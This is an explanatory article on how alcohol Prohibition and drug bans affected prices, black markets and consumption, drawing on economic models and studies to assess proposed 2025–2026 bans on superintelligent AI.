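# Alcohol and Drug Prohibition: Price Effects, Black Markets and Lessons for a Ban on Advanced AI

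## What did the alcohol and drug bans forbid, and why compare them with a ban on AI?

Prohibition was the US federal ban on making, selling and transporting alcohol, in force from January 1920 to December 1933. Drug prohibition refers to the laws, still in force almost everywhere, that forbid making, selling and usually possessing drugs such as heroin, cocaine and fentanyl. Both bans covered goods that millions of people still wanted to buy. They raised prices and cut consumption to some degree, but they also produced a black market, meaning trade in a banned good or trade that breaks the rules on who may buy it. Since 2025 a growing number of scientists and politicians have called for a ban on building the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and the older bans may help predict its effects.

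### Prohibition, 1920 to 1933

Prohibition rested on the Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution. The Senate proposed the amendment in December 1917, enough states had ratified it by January 16, 1919, and the ban took effect on January 17, 1920. The Volstead Act, which implemented the amendment, defined any drink with more than half a percent of alcohol as intoxicating, so the ban covered beer and wine as well as whiskey.

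Federal Prohibition banned most of the alcohol trade but mostly left drinkers alone. Federal law did not forbid people to drink or possess alcohol (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2020, *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*), so households could finish what they had bought before the ban. The law also allowed some home production, and it exempted commercial production and sale for medicinal and religious purposes, such as prescription whiskey and communion wine. These exceptions were small compared with the industry the law shut down. In the early 1900s, brewing was the fifth-largest manufacturing industry in the United States and produced nearly 19 gallons of beer a year for every American.

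Alcohol laws varied across the United States both during national Prohibition, from 1920 to 1933, and after it. Jacks and colleagues call it a misunderstanding to think that legal sales stopped everywhere in 1920 and resumed everywhere in 1933. States, counties and cities set their own rules on drinking and possession, and they enforced the federal ban to very different degrees. Maryland never passed an enforcement law, and New York repealed its law in 1923. By 1935, 40 states and 2,120 counties allowed at least some legal sales, while 8 states and 991 counties stayed dry. Comparing the whole country before and after either date therefore mismeasures the ban's effects, so economists have had to look for places that changed their rules at different times.

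Enforcement cost more than the ban's supporters expected. Wayne Wheeler of the Anti-Saloon League, the main lobby for Prohibition, thought $5 million a year would be ample. The federal enforcement budget was already $6.3 million in 1921 and reached $13.4 million in 1930. Thornton (1991), an economist writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, gives a lower starting figure, $4.4 million, for the Bureau of Prohibition, the agency in charge, and adds Coast Guard spending that averaged more than $13 million a year. Even so, the Bureau's 1930 budget came to about eleven cents per American. Thornton takes the rising budget as a sign of failure because, in his account, drinking rose along with it. But a budget total is a poor measure of enforcement intensity, which is policing and punishment relative to the size of the market. If the illegal trade doubles while the budget doubles, the average bootlegger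 faces no greater risk of punishment than before.

Prohibition ended quickly, in large part because governments needed money. The federal government had collected 35 percent of its revenue from brewing and distilling in 1914, according to figures that Jacks and colleagues cite, and it gave up that income under Prohibition. After the Great Depression drained public treasuries, taxing liquor became attractive again. Franklin Roosevelt signed a law permitting weak beer and wine in March 1933, and the Twenty-first Amendment ended Prohibition on December 5. The timing makes it hard for researchers to separate the effect of the law on drinking from the effect of income, because incomes were changing sharply in the same years and people drink less when they are poor.

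### Drug prohibition

The US federal government began restricting opiates and cocaine in 1914, before it banned alcohol, and still restricts them. Since 1961, United Nations treaties have committed nearly every country to limit such drugs to medical and scientific use. The drug ban is therefore only partial, as Prohibition was. Hospitals use fentanyl as a painkiller every day, for example, and it is also sold illegally.

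Drug laws usually punish buyers as well as sellers, which federal alcohol law did not, but the severe penalties are still for sellers. Under US federal law, a first conviction for possessing a drug for personal use carries at most a year in prison, while a first conviction for trafficking a kilogram of heroin normally carries at least ten. Police still arrest many users, because there are far more of them than sellers. The heavier penalties for sellers raise drug prices, because dealers who risk ten years in prison charge customers more to make up for the risk.

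### Elasticity, compute and model weights

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by one percent. Suppose a shop sells 100 bottles a week at $10 each, and the price rises by 10 percent, to $11. If the elasticity is -0.5, sales fall by 5 percent, to 95 bottles. Demand is called inelastic when the elasticity is between 0 and -1, as it is here. Customers buy less but spend more, $1,045 a week instead of $1,000. If the elasticity were -2, sales would fall to 80 bottles and revenue to $880. So when demand for a drug is inelastic, a ban that raises its price can reduce drug use while increasing sellers' revenue.

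An AI model of the kind now in wide use is a very large file of numbers. The numbers start out random. Developers then feed the model enormous amounts of text and other data and set it tasks, while software repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the model's output. This expensive computation is called a training run. For the largest models, it uses many thousands of specialised chips in data centres for weeks or months. Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI systems.

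The finished file of numbers is called the model weights, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. Training is expensive and conspicuous, but it only has to be done once. After that, a developer can copy the file, and running the copy takes a small fraction of the hardware that training took. Every bottle of liquor, by contrast, has to be made, which works against any simple comparison with AI.

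Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time, so the term covers different systems each year. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. President Donald Trump announced in September 2026 that he would call AI in general "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The proposals for a ban all use the word in the older, narrower sense.

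### The proposals to ban superintelligence

The idea of a ban on advanced AI reached a wide public on October 22, 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories of the one-sentence statement "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and under control, and until the public strongly supports it.

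The unusual mix of signatories made news in itself. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. The first to sign also included Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026). The number of signatures soon passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. Later totals conflict. The statement's own site has shown 71,390, while the Future of Life Institute's list of its open letters appears to give 134,015.

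Some supporters dislike the word "ban". One signatory, quoted in The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*, described the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures and "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". The distinction has some merit, because the 2025 statement includes conditions for lifting the ban, while the Eighteenth Amendment had none and ending it took another amendment. However, nobody has specified how to tell when scientists agree enough.

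On September 23, 2026, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill would outlaw superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

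How much the bill would ban depends on how it defines superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute uses the term for systems that significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* sets a lower threshold. It includes systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, systems that someone could easily modify to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, the bill would also forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. One of these traits is the capacity to automate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can do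 this, so Reason argues that the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies already build.

The objection looks sound as a reading of the text. The Volstead Act set an alcohol limit that a chemist could measure, but nobody can yet measure how close a model is to superintelligence, especially before training it. A ban meant to prevent superintelligence therefore has to stop something short of it, and the closest thing is frontier AI. The bill's scope also resembles drug law more than Prohibition, because it would punish possession. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and firms could face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". Under the original Volstead Act, a first illegal sale of liquor carried at most six months in prison.

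Casar has since proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI in repeated rounds. In an interview released on November 11, 2026, he said the bill should be a priority for the next Congress and might attract Republican votes.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on September 8, 2026 to prohibit developing, deploying and operating superintelligent systems. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it. More than 70 members of the two houses of Parliament, including 15 former ministers, urged the prime minister to support the bill, but the government declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Parliament set the second reading for November 13. Bills that individual members bring without government backing very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek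 ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. By early December 2026, neither the British bill nor the American one had become law.

### Why compare AI with alcohol and drugs?

Opponents of a ban expect it to drive the work underground or abroad. *The misguided crusade against superintelligence*, an opinion piece in Mindplex, adapts the old slogan about guns to argue that if superintelligence is outlawed, only outlaws will have it. It predicts that criminal groups will develop black-market versions from leaked code or in hidden laboratories, and that China will press ahead unchecked. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that favours technological innovation, also raised the concern about China on the day Sanders announced his bill. It argued that an American ban would give China a strategic advantage and leave the underlying risks in place. Neither source estimates how large the hidden activity would be.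 The history of alcohol and drug bans might show whether predictions like these tend to come true.

Supporters reply that AI is much easier to police. A bootlegger could make spirits with a copper pot, sugar and a fire, whereas a frontier training run needs a building full of electrical equipment and thousands of scarce chips, which few companies can supply. The supporters' plans make use of this. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, propose an agreement led by the United States and China to restrict the scale of AI training. The agreement centres on verification because the parties do not trust each other. Sanders and Casar want export controls as part of an effort to stop superintelligence anywhere in the world. However, Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to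 Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that inspectors would have trouble telling harmless AI work from dangerous work.

Supporters also tend to prefer a comparison with nuclear weapons. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed the 2025 statement, makes it in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, and Sanders and Casar modelled their prison terms on those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Each side has picked the precedent that suits it. A frontier training run is closer to uranium enrichment than to brewing in cost and visibility. But unmet demand feeds black markets, and a great many people and firms would pay for better AI, whereas there has never been consumer demand for warheads.

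Arguments about bans tend to mix two questions, and the evidence on each is different. The first is how much a ban reduces the activity, whether that means less drinking and drug injection or smaller or later runs of the largest AI training. The second is what harms the ban adds, such as gang killings, bribed police and poisoned liquor, or, for AI, secret projects whose safety nobody checks. A ban may reduce the activity and still add serious harms. Even the effects on public health can be mixed. Jacks and colleagues found that fatal accidents, which include poisonings from bad liquor, fell in cities that made alcohol legal again, while their earlier work found that infant deaths rose in counties that did the same. They also note that few studies have examined Prohibition's effects, given how large an intervention it was.

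The first question is also harder to answer for AI than for alcohol. Every drink that Prohibition prevented served its supporters' aim, so halving drinking would arguably have achieved about half of what they wanted. People who want to ban superintelligence fear what a single system might do, so a ban that stopped nine dangerous projects out of ten might buy valuable time or might fail.

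## How does a ban raise the price of a product that people go on buying?

A ban on selling cuts consumption mainly by making the product more expensive and harder to find. How far the price rises depends on the risks and expenses that sellers take on by breaking the law, so illegality alone does not guarantee a higher price. Illegal bookmakers charge about as much as legal ones, according to a draft by Reuter and Caulkins, *Purity, price and production*, while a gram of cocaine that leaves Colombia for about a dollar sells for more than $100 in Chicago. A bookmaker has no stock for the police to seize and probably runs little risk of a long sentence.

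### Risks and prices

In *Risks and Prices*, the economist Peter Reuter and the public policy scholar Mark Kleiman (1986) worked out how those costs reach the customer. They treated drug dealing as a business that people enter to make money. Dealers lose some of their stock to the police, spend money on hiding the rest, and risk prison or violence. They charge customers enough to cover all of this. The part of the price that covers the danger is called risk compensation. In *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, Caulkins and Reuter (2010) compare it to the extra pay that miners and deep-sea divers get over construction workers who do similar work in safer places.

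Competition keeps dealers' compensation for risk in line with the danger. Selling drugs takes little skill or capital, so newcomers keep arriving as long as dealing pays better than the other work open to them. Caulkins and MacCoun (2003), in *Limited Rationality and the Limits of Supply Reduction*, illustrate this with earlier estimates for people who sold drugs regularly in Washington, D.C., in the 1980s. Such a dealer made about $27,000 a year after paying for the drugs, and each year faced a 7 percent risk of serious injury, a 1.4 percent risk of death and a 22 percent risk of prison, where the average stay was 18 months. If an injury counts as a loss of $30,000, each percentage point of the risk of death as $7,500, and a year in prison as $27,000, the risks add up to about $21,500 a year. That leaves $5,500, or $6.65 per hour of selling, which is close to the roughly $7 an hour that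 dealers with legal jobs typically earned in those jobs.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because researchers had to guess the dollar values of injury and death. If dealers value each percentage point of the risk of death at $10,000, the return falls to about $2.40 an hour.

Caulkins and MacCoun also doubt that dealers weigh risks this carefully. Dealers usually decide one batch at a time whether to buy and resell, and each batch takes between a few hours and a week. The chance of getting through one batch without arrest or death is better than 99 percent, but over a year of 60 batches it drops to about 64 percent. Dealers also tend to underestimate the risk of prison because they no longer see the colleagues who were sent there. And a dealer can stay in business for years while charging too little to make up for that risk, whereas a shop that charges too little to cover its rent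 soon runs out of cash. Tougher enforcement may therefore raise prices late, or by less than the theory implies. Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive*, found little evidence that it raises them at all once a ban is in place.

### What cocaine buyers paid for

Caulkins and Reuter estimated where the money went when an American bought cocaine in 1990.

| Cost | Share of the retail price |
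|---|---|
| Compensation for the risk of injury or death | 33% |
| Compensation for the risk of prison | 24% |
| Retail labour | 13% |
| Importing | 12% |
| Seized drugs and other assets | 8–11% |
| Higher-level labour | about 3% |
| Money laundering fees | 2–4% |
| Packaging, processing and storage | about 2% |
| Wholesale price in Colombia | 1% |

Compensation for danger made up 57 percent of the price of cocaine, and most of the cost of importing it should be counted as compensation for danger too. A courier company would carry a kilogram of a legal good from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, while smugglers added about $13,500 to the price of a kilogram of cocaine over the same distance.

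The largest figure in the table is also among the least certain. It rests on data from the late 1980s, when the cocaine trade was near its most violent, and Caulkins and Reuter warn that it may not hold for other times and places. In their draft, they put physical risk at about 40 percent of costs and attribute that figure to the same 1998 study. They also roughly check the prison figure, using all illegal drugs in the early 2000s. If the roughly 500,000 people then incarcerated for drug offences each wanted $40,000 for every year they served, the total would be $20 billion a year. That is 40 percent of the value that the trade added to drugs within the United States, well above the 24 percent for cocaine in 1990.

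The ban also raises the cost of ordinary work. Dealers dilute and package cocaine by hand. Simple machines do the same job for sugar at a small fraction of the cost, but a machine stays in one place, where police can find it. (A data centre is even harder to move, which matters for a ban on AI.) For similar reasons, dealers keep only small stocks where they sell and have to watch for police and robbers. They cannot advertise freely or take a supplier to court. Even if police make few arrests, the threat of enforcement imposes many of these costs because it keeps sellers from settling at a known address.

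### A formula for the price

Three economists later put this reasoning into algebra. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, assume that many sellers compete and that all have the same costs. The price then depends on five quantities:

- c is the cost of supplying one unit if the trade were legal.
- A is what the seller spends per unit on avoiding the police, including the cost of working inefficiently.
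- p is the probability that the police catch the seller with a given unit.
- F is the punishment for each unit caught, expressed in money.
- θ (theta) is p/(1 - p), the odds of getting caught.

A seller spends c + A on every unit and on average bears a punishment of pF. But only a share 1 - p of the units reaches a customer, so those units have to cover the cost of the seized ones too. Competition pushes the price down to the level at which sellers just break even:

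P = (c + A + pF) / (1 - p)

Substituting θ gives the version that Becker and colleagues use:

P = (c + A)(1 + θ) + θF

Suppose that c is $10, A is $5, p is one third and F is $20. Then θ is one half, and the price is 15 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 20 = $32.50. We can check this by counting units. Three units cost the seller $45. The police seize one and impose a punishment equivalent to a $20 fine, so the seller must recover $65 from the remaining two units, or $32.50 each. This is $22.50 more than the legal price of $10. Hiding accounts for $5 of the difference, replacing seized goods for $7.50 and punishment for $10.

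Sellers spend more on hiding as long as each extra dollar saves them more than a dollar in seizures and punishment. If a seller who spent nothing on hiding lost half of all units, the break-even price would be $40, so the $5 spent on hiding in this example saves more than it costs. Harsher punishment makes it worthwhile to spend more on hiding.

Sellers can break even on average while some make large fortunes. In the example, a seller makes $17.50 on each unit that gets through and loses $35 on each unit that the police catch. Two units in three get through, so the gains and losses cancel out. If F doubles to $40 and nothing else changes, the price rises to $42.50 and the profit on each successful sale rises to $27.50, but the average seller is no better off. Aziani (2026), in *On Reuter’s Contribution to Drug Policy Debate*, makes the same distinction: tougher enforcement can bring more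 cash into the trade without making it more profitable once the risks are counted. The cash still matters because dealers who stay out of prison can use it to bribe officials.

### How much buyers cut back, and what they spend

In the example, the illegal price is 3.25 times the legal one. For a change this large, economists often assume a constant elasticity, which means that the quantity bought is multiplied by the price ratio raised to the power of the elasticity. With an elasticity of -0.5, people who bought 100 units at the legal price buy 100 × 3.25^(-0.5), or about 55, at the illegal price.

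| | Price | Units bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | $10 | 100 | $1,000 |
| Banned, elasticity -0.5 | $32.50 | about 55 | about $1,800 |
| Banned, elasticity -1.5 | $32.50 | about 17 | about $555 |

The ban raises spending by 80 percent at an elasticity of -0.5 and cuts it by almost half at -1.5.

Caulkins and Reuter call the elasticity perhaps the most important number for judging what restrictions on supply can achieve, because it determines how a price rise changes both how much of a drug people use and how much they spend on it. Overdoses and addiction depend on use, while corruption, fights between dealers and thefts by users who need money depend more on spending. A successful crackdown on a drug with inelastic demand could therefore reduce overdoses but increase burglaries.

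Most estimates of the price elasticity of demand for illegal drugs lie between 0 and -1, with a central value of about -0.5, according to Becker and colleagues. They consider none of the estimates reliable, because data on illegal prices and quantities are scarce. Few of the studies allow for the possibility that people with an addiction respond more to a price rise over several years than at first. If long-run demand is much more elastic than -0.5, a ban looks better than it does on the short-run estimates.

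### When is enforcement worth the cost?

Becker and colleagues also ask when punishing sellers leaves society better off. They assume that sellers make no profit on average, so everything buyers spend goes on real costs such as labour, lost goods and time in prison. With an elasticity of -0.5, the ban in the example moves society from 100 units that cost $1,000 to supply to 55 units that cost about $1,800. Society spends about $800 more and gets 45 fewer units. This leaves it better off only if those 45 units would have done more harm than good, by at least about $18 each on average. The calculation excludes government spending on police, courts and prisons.

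The general version uses marginal social value, the value to society of one more unit after subtracting the harm it does. A unit that gives its buyer $10 of benefit and does $4 of harm to other people has a marginal social value of $6. Under a tax that cost nothing to collect, the $4 of harm would be enough reason to reduce consumption. Punishing sellers, however, makes the remaining units more expensive to supply. When demand is inelastic, total costs rise as consumption falls. If the lost units had positive marginal social value, society loses that value and also bears the higher costs, so the best level of enforcement is zero even if police work is free.

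Starting from a free market, a little enforcement is justified only if the marginal social value of the product is below its marginal revenue, the change in total spending when buyers take one more unit. Marginal revenue equals P(1 + 1/ε), where P is the price and ε is the elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of -0.5, marginal revenue is -P, so even a slightly negative social value is not enough to justify enforcement. If the price is $10, the social value must be below -$10. Since the buyer values the last unit at $10, that unit must do more than $20 of harm. At an elasticity of -1.5, marginal revenue is a third of the price, so a little enforcement is justified only if the marginal social value is below a third of what the buyer pays.

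People can accept this argument and still disagree about drug policy. Someone who thinks that the typical dose of heroin leaves the user and the user's family much worse off will put the social value of heroin use far below zero and may favour heavy enforcement. Becker and colleagues do not say what the value is. Their result counts most against bans on goods that do moderate harm, where a government might assume that any reduction in use is an improvement. The result also leaves room for advertising campaigns against drug use. These reduce demand without raising sellers' costs, so a cheap and effective campaign can be worthwhile even when demand is inelastic.

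### Why might a tax reduce consumption more?

Instead of wastefully raising sellers' costs, the government could legalise the product and tax it. In the example, illegal sellers need $32.50 to break even, and a tax of just under $22.50 would let licensed firms sell for slightly less than $32.50. Buyers would still take about 55 units and spend about $1,800, but supplying the units would cost only $555, and the government would collect almost $1,250 in tax. Illegal sellers could not match the legal price, so the police would have few of them to catch.

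A government could then raise the price further than it would under a ban by threatening illegal sellers with heavier punishment. The threat would raise the price those sellers need to charge, which would let the government raise the tax too. In a market with no illegal sales, the threat costs little to maintain, because there are few offenders to arrest and imprison. Becker and colleagues conclude that, if demand is inelastic, the best tax would lead to a higher price and lower consumption than the best-run ban.

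Chicago Booth, the business school of the University of Chicago, gives a larger example from the same research, using assumed figures. In this example, Americans spend $60 billion on illegal drugs, enforcement accounts for $45 billion of that, and the trade does another $45 billion of damage to everyone else. Supplying drugs then costs society $105 billion. A tax that produced the same price would cut the cost of supply to $15 billion and raise $45 billion in revenue.

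The argument depends on several assumptions. One of the weakest, which Becker and colleagues acknowledge, is that legalisation would not greatly increase demand. Some people avoid cocaine because they fear arrest, dislike breaking the law or do not know a dealer, and a licensed shop would remove all three obstacles. The tax would then have to be higher to keep consumption where it was. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on this point as unclear.

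A government may also be unable to collect a very high tax. In Australia, which taxes tobacco heavily, legal cigarettes cost nearly A$50 a pack and smuggled ones about A$15, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Extent of Australia’s Illicit Tobacco Crisis Coming to Light*. The national statistics bureau estimates that the black market's share of nicotine consumption rose from 12 percent in 2017 to 80 percent in 2025, AAP's *New data lights up enormity of tobacco black market* reported. Total nicotine consumption grew by 40 percent over the same years, while the population grew by 14 percent. UMSU, the University of Melbourne's student union, cites lower official estimates of the illegal share, 25 percent from the tax office for 2023–24 and 55 percent from the government's tobacco commissioner for 2024–25. The statistics bureau measures nicotine in wastewater, so it cannot distinguish cigarettes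 from vapes. Since Australia lets only pharmacies sell vapes, some of the illegal nicotine results from the ban on other sellers and not from the tobacco tax.

Australians disagree about the cause. Many economists blame the tax. The commissioner, Amber Shuhyta, has called instead for better intelligence and tougher laws, according to Michael West Media's *‘Simple’ tax solution dismissed as illegal tobacco cure* (2026), and Generation Vape's *Illicit tobacco use by Australian young adults* (2026) blames weak controls on supply. In the model, both the tax and enforcement matter, because a tax works only while the legal price stays below what smugglers need to charge. With smuggled packs at A$15, Australia would have to cut the legal price by about 70 percent or more than triple the smugglers' costs. Raising their costs that much would mean arresting many people, at least at first, because enforcement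 in the model is cheap only when illegal sellers have never entered the market or have already left it.

Legal cannabis shops in the United States had to win customers from established dealers. Auriol, Mesnard and Perrault (2023), in *Weeding out the Dealers*, calculated how low legal prices would have to be to put dealers out of business. In most states that legalised the drug, legal prices were well above that level. Their model also implies that legalisation raises cannabis use, and they recommend combining legalisation with better legal products and penalties for illegal sellers.

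A ban can also be easier to enforce than a tax. Becker and colleagues cite Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer's point that possession of a banned good is itself evidence of a crime. Under a tax, the police have to show that nobody paid it. A tax also depends on firms that prefer to stay within the law. America's brewers and distillers were such firms before Prohibition, but no such industry exists for heroin.

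The assumption of competition matters less than it might seem. If a single cartel controlled supply and the elasticity of demand were constant, tougher enforcement would change prices and spending by the same percentages as it would under competition. But a cartel facing an elasticity of -0.5 would keep raising its price, because it could earn more by selling less. Estimates near -0.5 therefore suggest that no such cartel exists. Weaker forms of market power are harder to rule out. Auriol, Mesnard and Perrault (2019), in *Defeating Crime*, argue that repression encourages criminal networks to form cartels. Part of what buyers spend would then be criminal profit rather than a real cost to society, and whether this makes the ban look less wasteful depends on whether those profits should count as a benefit.

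### From the border to the street

The formula treats the trade as a single step, but a drug is resold many times before it reaches users, and governments often concentrate on the early sales. Suppose that heroin costs $50,000 a kilogram when it enters the United States at El Paso, and that dealers in Chicago sell it in small doses for the equivalent of $500,000 a kilogram. Better border control then raises the import price to $75,000. Caulkins and Reuter use this example to contrast two models of what happens to the street price.

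In the additive model, imported heroin is a raw material like any other. The wholesaler pays $25,000 more per kilogram and passes that sum on, as does each dealer down the chain. The street price rises to about $525,000, or slightly more because dealers must replace heroin they lose along the way. A 50 percent increase at the border therefore raises the user's price by about 5 percent.

In the multiplicative model, each dealer adds a percentage to the purchase price, so the street price also rises by 50 percent, to $750,000. This model makes sense if the main costs depend on the value of the drugs. A courier has more reason to steal a package worth $75,000 than one worth $50,000, and a dealer has to spend more to guard it.

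Border control is much more useful if the multiplicative model is right, but the evidence is mixed. Cocaine prices in the 1980s and early 1990s fitted that model well, as wholesale and retail prices fell by similar percentages. But something else, such as more efficient smuggling and dealing, may have lowered both. Desimone (2006), in *The Relationship Between Illegal Drug Prices at the Retail User and Seller*, tested the two models on marijuana and cocaine prices from American cities between 1985 and 2000. The data were strong evidence against a constant ratio between what retail sellers paid and what users paid, and supported a constant difference, as in the additive model. Some researchers had suggested that markups are percentages near the street, where a gram is most expensive, and fixed sums higher up the chain. Desimone's result counts against this because it comes from the last step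 of the chain, where they expected percentages.

The additive model also explains why large seizures abroad can have so little effect. If police seize a third of all shipments, traffickers can send 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram they want to deliver. The extra half kilogram costs very little near the coca fields, so the street price hardly changes and users go on buying almost as much. Farmers then have to grow more coca to supply nearly the same number of users. Aziani cites several studies that found this pattern for cocaine.

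Police would have more effect on the price if they could make street dealing riskier, since most of the markup arises there. Reuter and Kleiman pointed out in 1986 that this was hard to do because the markets for marijuana and cocaine were enormous and few of the final sales took place in public.

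## How much did Prohibition cut drinking?

No official figures exist for how much Americans drank between 1920 and 1933. The government had previously tracked drinking through alcohol taxes, which bootleggers didn't pay. Economists therefore estimate drinking from its consequences, such as liver disease and arrests for drunkenness. The best-known estimate is that drinking first fell to about 30 percent of its earlier level, then rose to 60 or 70 percent. Researchers dispute how much of the drop the ban caused, since part of it came before 1920 and drinking barely rose when the ban ended.

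### Estimating drinking from deaths and arrests

The usual method starts with years when alcohol was legal and sales figures exist. Researchers measure how closely some consequence of drinking followed sales in those years. They then assume that the same relationship held under Prohibition, and work backwards to the amount people drank. The most common choice is cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver that heavy drinking often causes. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, fitted a line to American figures for 1900–1919 and 1935–1950:

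cirrhosis deaths per 100,000 people = 0.94 + 1.85 × litres of pure alcohol per person per year

During Prohibition the cirrhosis death rate averaged 7.3, which corresponds to 3.4 litres a year. In the other years between 1900 and 1997 it averaged 11.5, or 5.7 litres. By this simple estimate, Americans drank 40 percent less under Prohibition. The estimate is rough because changes in drinking account for only about 65 percent of the variation in deaths, and cirrhosis can take years to kill.

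In 1991 the economists Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, applied the method to four indicators: deaths from cirrhosis, deaths from alcoholism, hospital admissions for alcoholic psychosis and arrests for drunkenness. They used data from years outside 1920–35 to work out how each indicator was related to drinking. They estimated that drinking fell to about 30 percent of its pre-Prohibition level at the start of Prohibition, then rose to 60 to 70 percent within several years. Using four indicators helps because they have different faults. For example, arrests depend on how strict the police are, which doesn't affect deaths from cirrhosis.

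The death rate from alcoholism also collapsed and then partly recovered. According to yearly figures in the Schaffer Online Library of Drug Policy, it averaged 5.2 per 100,000 from 1910 to 1917, fell to 1.0 in 1920 and averaged 3.9 from 1926 to 1929. It stopped rising around 1927, about a quarter below its 1910–1917 average, even though bad liquor was probably adding to the deaths. These figures don't support Thornton's claims, in a paper for the Cato Institute, that the rate returned to its level before the First World War and that drinking would probably have passed its old level if Prohibition had continued.

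In *The Economic Aspects of Prohibition* (1932), the economist Warburton made three separate estimates of drinking, from sources of production, death rates and drunkenness arrests. Thornton reports that Warburton found Americans bought perhaps 20 percent less alcohol in 1927–30 than in 1911–14. Warburton wrote before repeal, so he could not check his methods against the years after 1933, as Miron and Zwiebel later did.

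### How much of the fall did the ban cause?

These percentages depend on the baseline year. The average adult drank about 2.5 gallons of pure alcohol a year from 1900 to 1915 but two gallons by 1916, according to Boston University's *The 100th Anniversary of Prohibition Reminds Us That Bans Rarely Work*. If drinking in the late 1920s was 60 to 70 percent of the higher figure, it was 75 to 88 percent of the lower one. Sources also disagree about when the earlier decline began. Thornton puts its start at 1910, while Dills and Miron see no sign of it in sales before 1918.

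Cirrhosis deaths began to fall in 1908, fell faster from about 1916 and had almost reached their low by 1919. Earlier writers compared years such as 1915 and 1925 and credited Prohibition with halving cirrhosis. Dills and Miron object that most of this drop happened before the ban took effect.

Thirty-one states had gone dry by 1918, but Dills and Miron conclude that their laws had little or no effect on cirrhosis. Most of those states were rural, and 52 percent of Americans still lived in wet ones. Many of the laws were also weak. Alabama, for example, let any citizen import two quarts of spirits or five gallons of beer every 15 days. Cirrhosis fell most in states that stayed wet until 1920, such as New York and Pennsylvania.

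Federal wartime measures are harder to dismiss. Congress stopped the distilling of spirits from foodstuffs in August 1917, closed the breweries in September 1918 and banned sales of liquor for drinking from July 1919. Dills and Miron doubt that these measures explain much, because Congress didn't fund enforcement and people could still drink existing stocks. They point instead to falling immigration, and to the war and the 1918 influenza epidemic, which killed many people who might otherwise have died of cirrhosis. Those factors may explain the fall in cirrhosis deaths, but alcoholism deaths halved between 1917 and 1918, just after distilling stopped. Thornton notes that death rates from drink also fell in Britain, Denmark and Ireland during the war. However, Britain had shortened pub hours and raised alcohol taxes, so it doesn't show what would have happened without restrictions.

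To isolate the effect of Prohibition, Dills and Miron modelled cirrhosis deaths state by state. They allowed for the previous year's rate, income, alcohol taxes, the age of the population and the wartime years, and used British cirrhosis deaths as a rough measure of changing attitudes to drink. They then simulated the death rate without Prohibition. Across 20 versions of the model, the estimated effect of Prohibition ranged from a 31 percent reduction in cirrhosis deaths to a 21 percent increase. The average was a 12.6 percent reduction, which they summarise as a reduction of 10 to 20 percent.

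Dills and Miron estimate that cirrhosis changes by 0.4 to 0.7 percent for each 1 percent change in alcohol consumption. If so, their result, a 10 to 20 percent fall in cirrhosis, implies a 14 to 43 percent fall in drinking. This range includes Miron and Zwiebel's estimate of 30 to 40 percent, so the two studies conflict less than they appear to.

Dills, Jacobson and Miron, in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, used drunkenness arrests to estimate drinking, since arrests respond to it faster than cirrhosis does. Their data came from two campaign groups' surveys of police departments. The World League Against Alcoholism, which supported Prohibition, covered up to 301 cities from 1910 to 1923, and the Moderation League, which opposed it, covered up to 599 from 1914 to 1925. Before 1920, both sets of figures had followed alcohol sales closely. After allowing for other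 influences, Dills and colleagues found that Prohibition cut arrests by 20 to 30 percent in 1920–22 and had roughly no effect in 1923–25.

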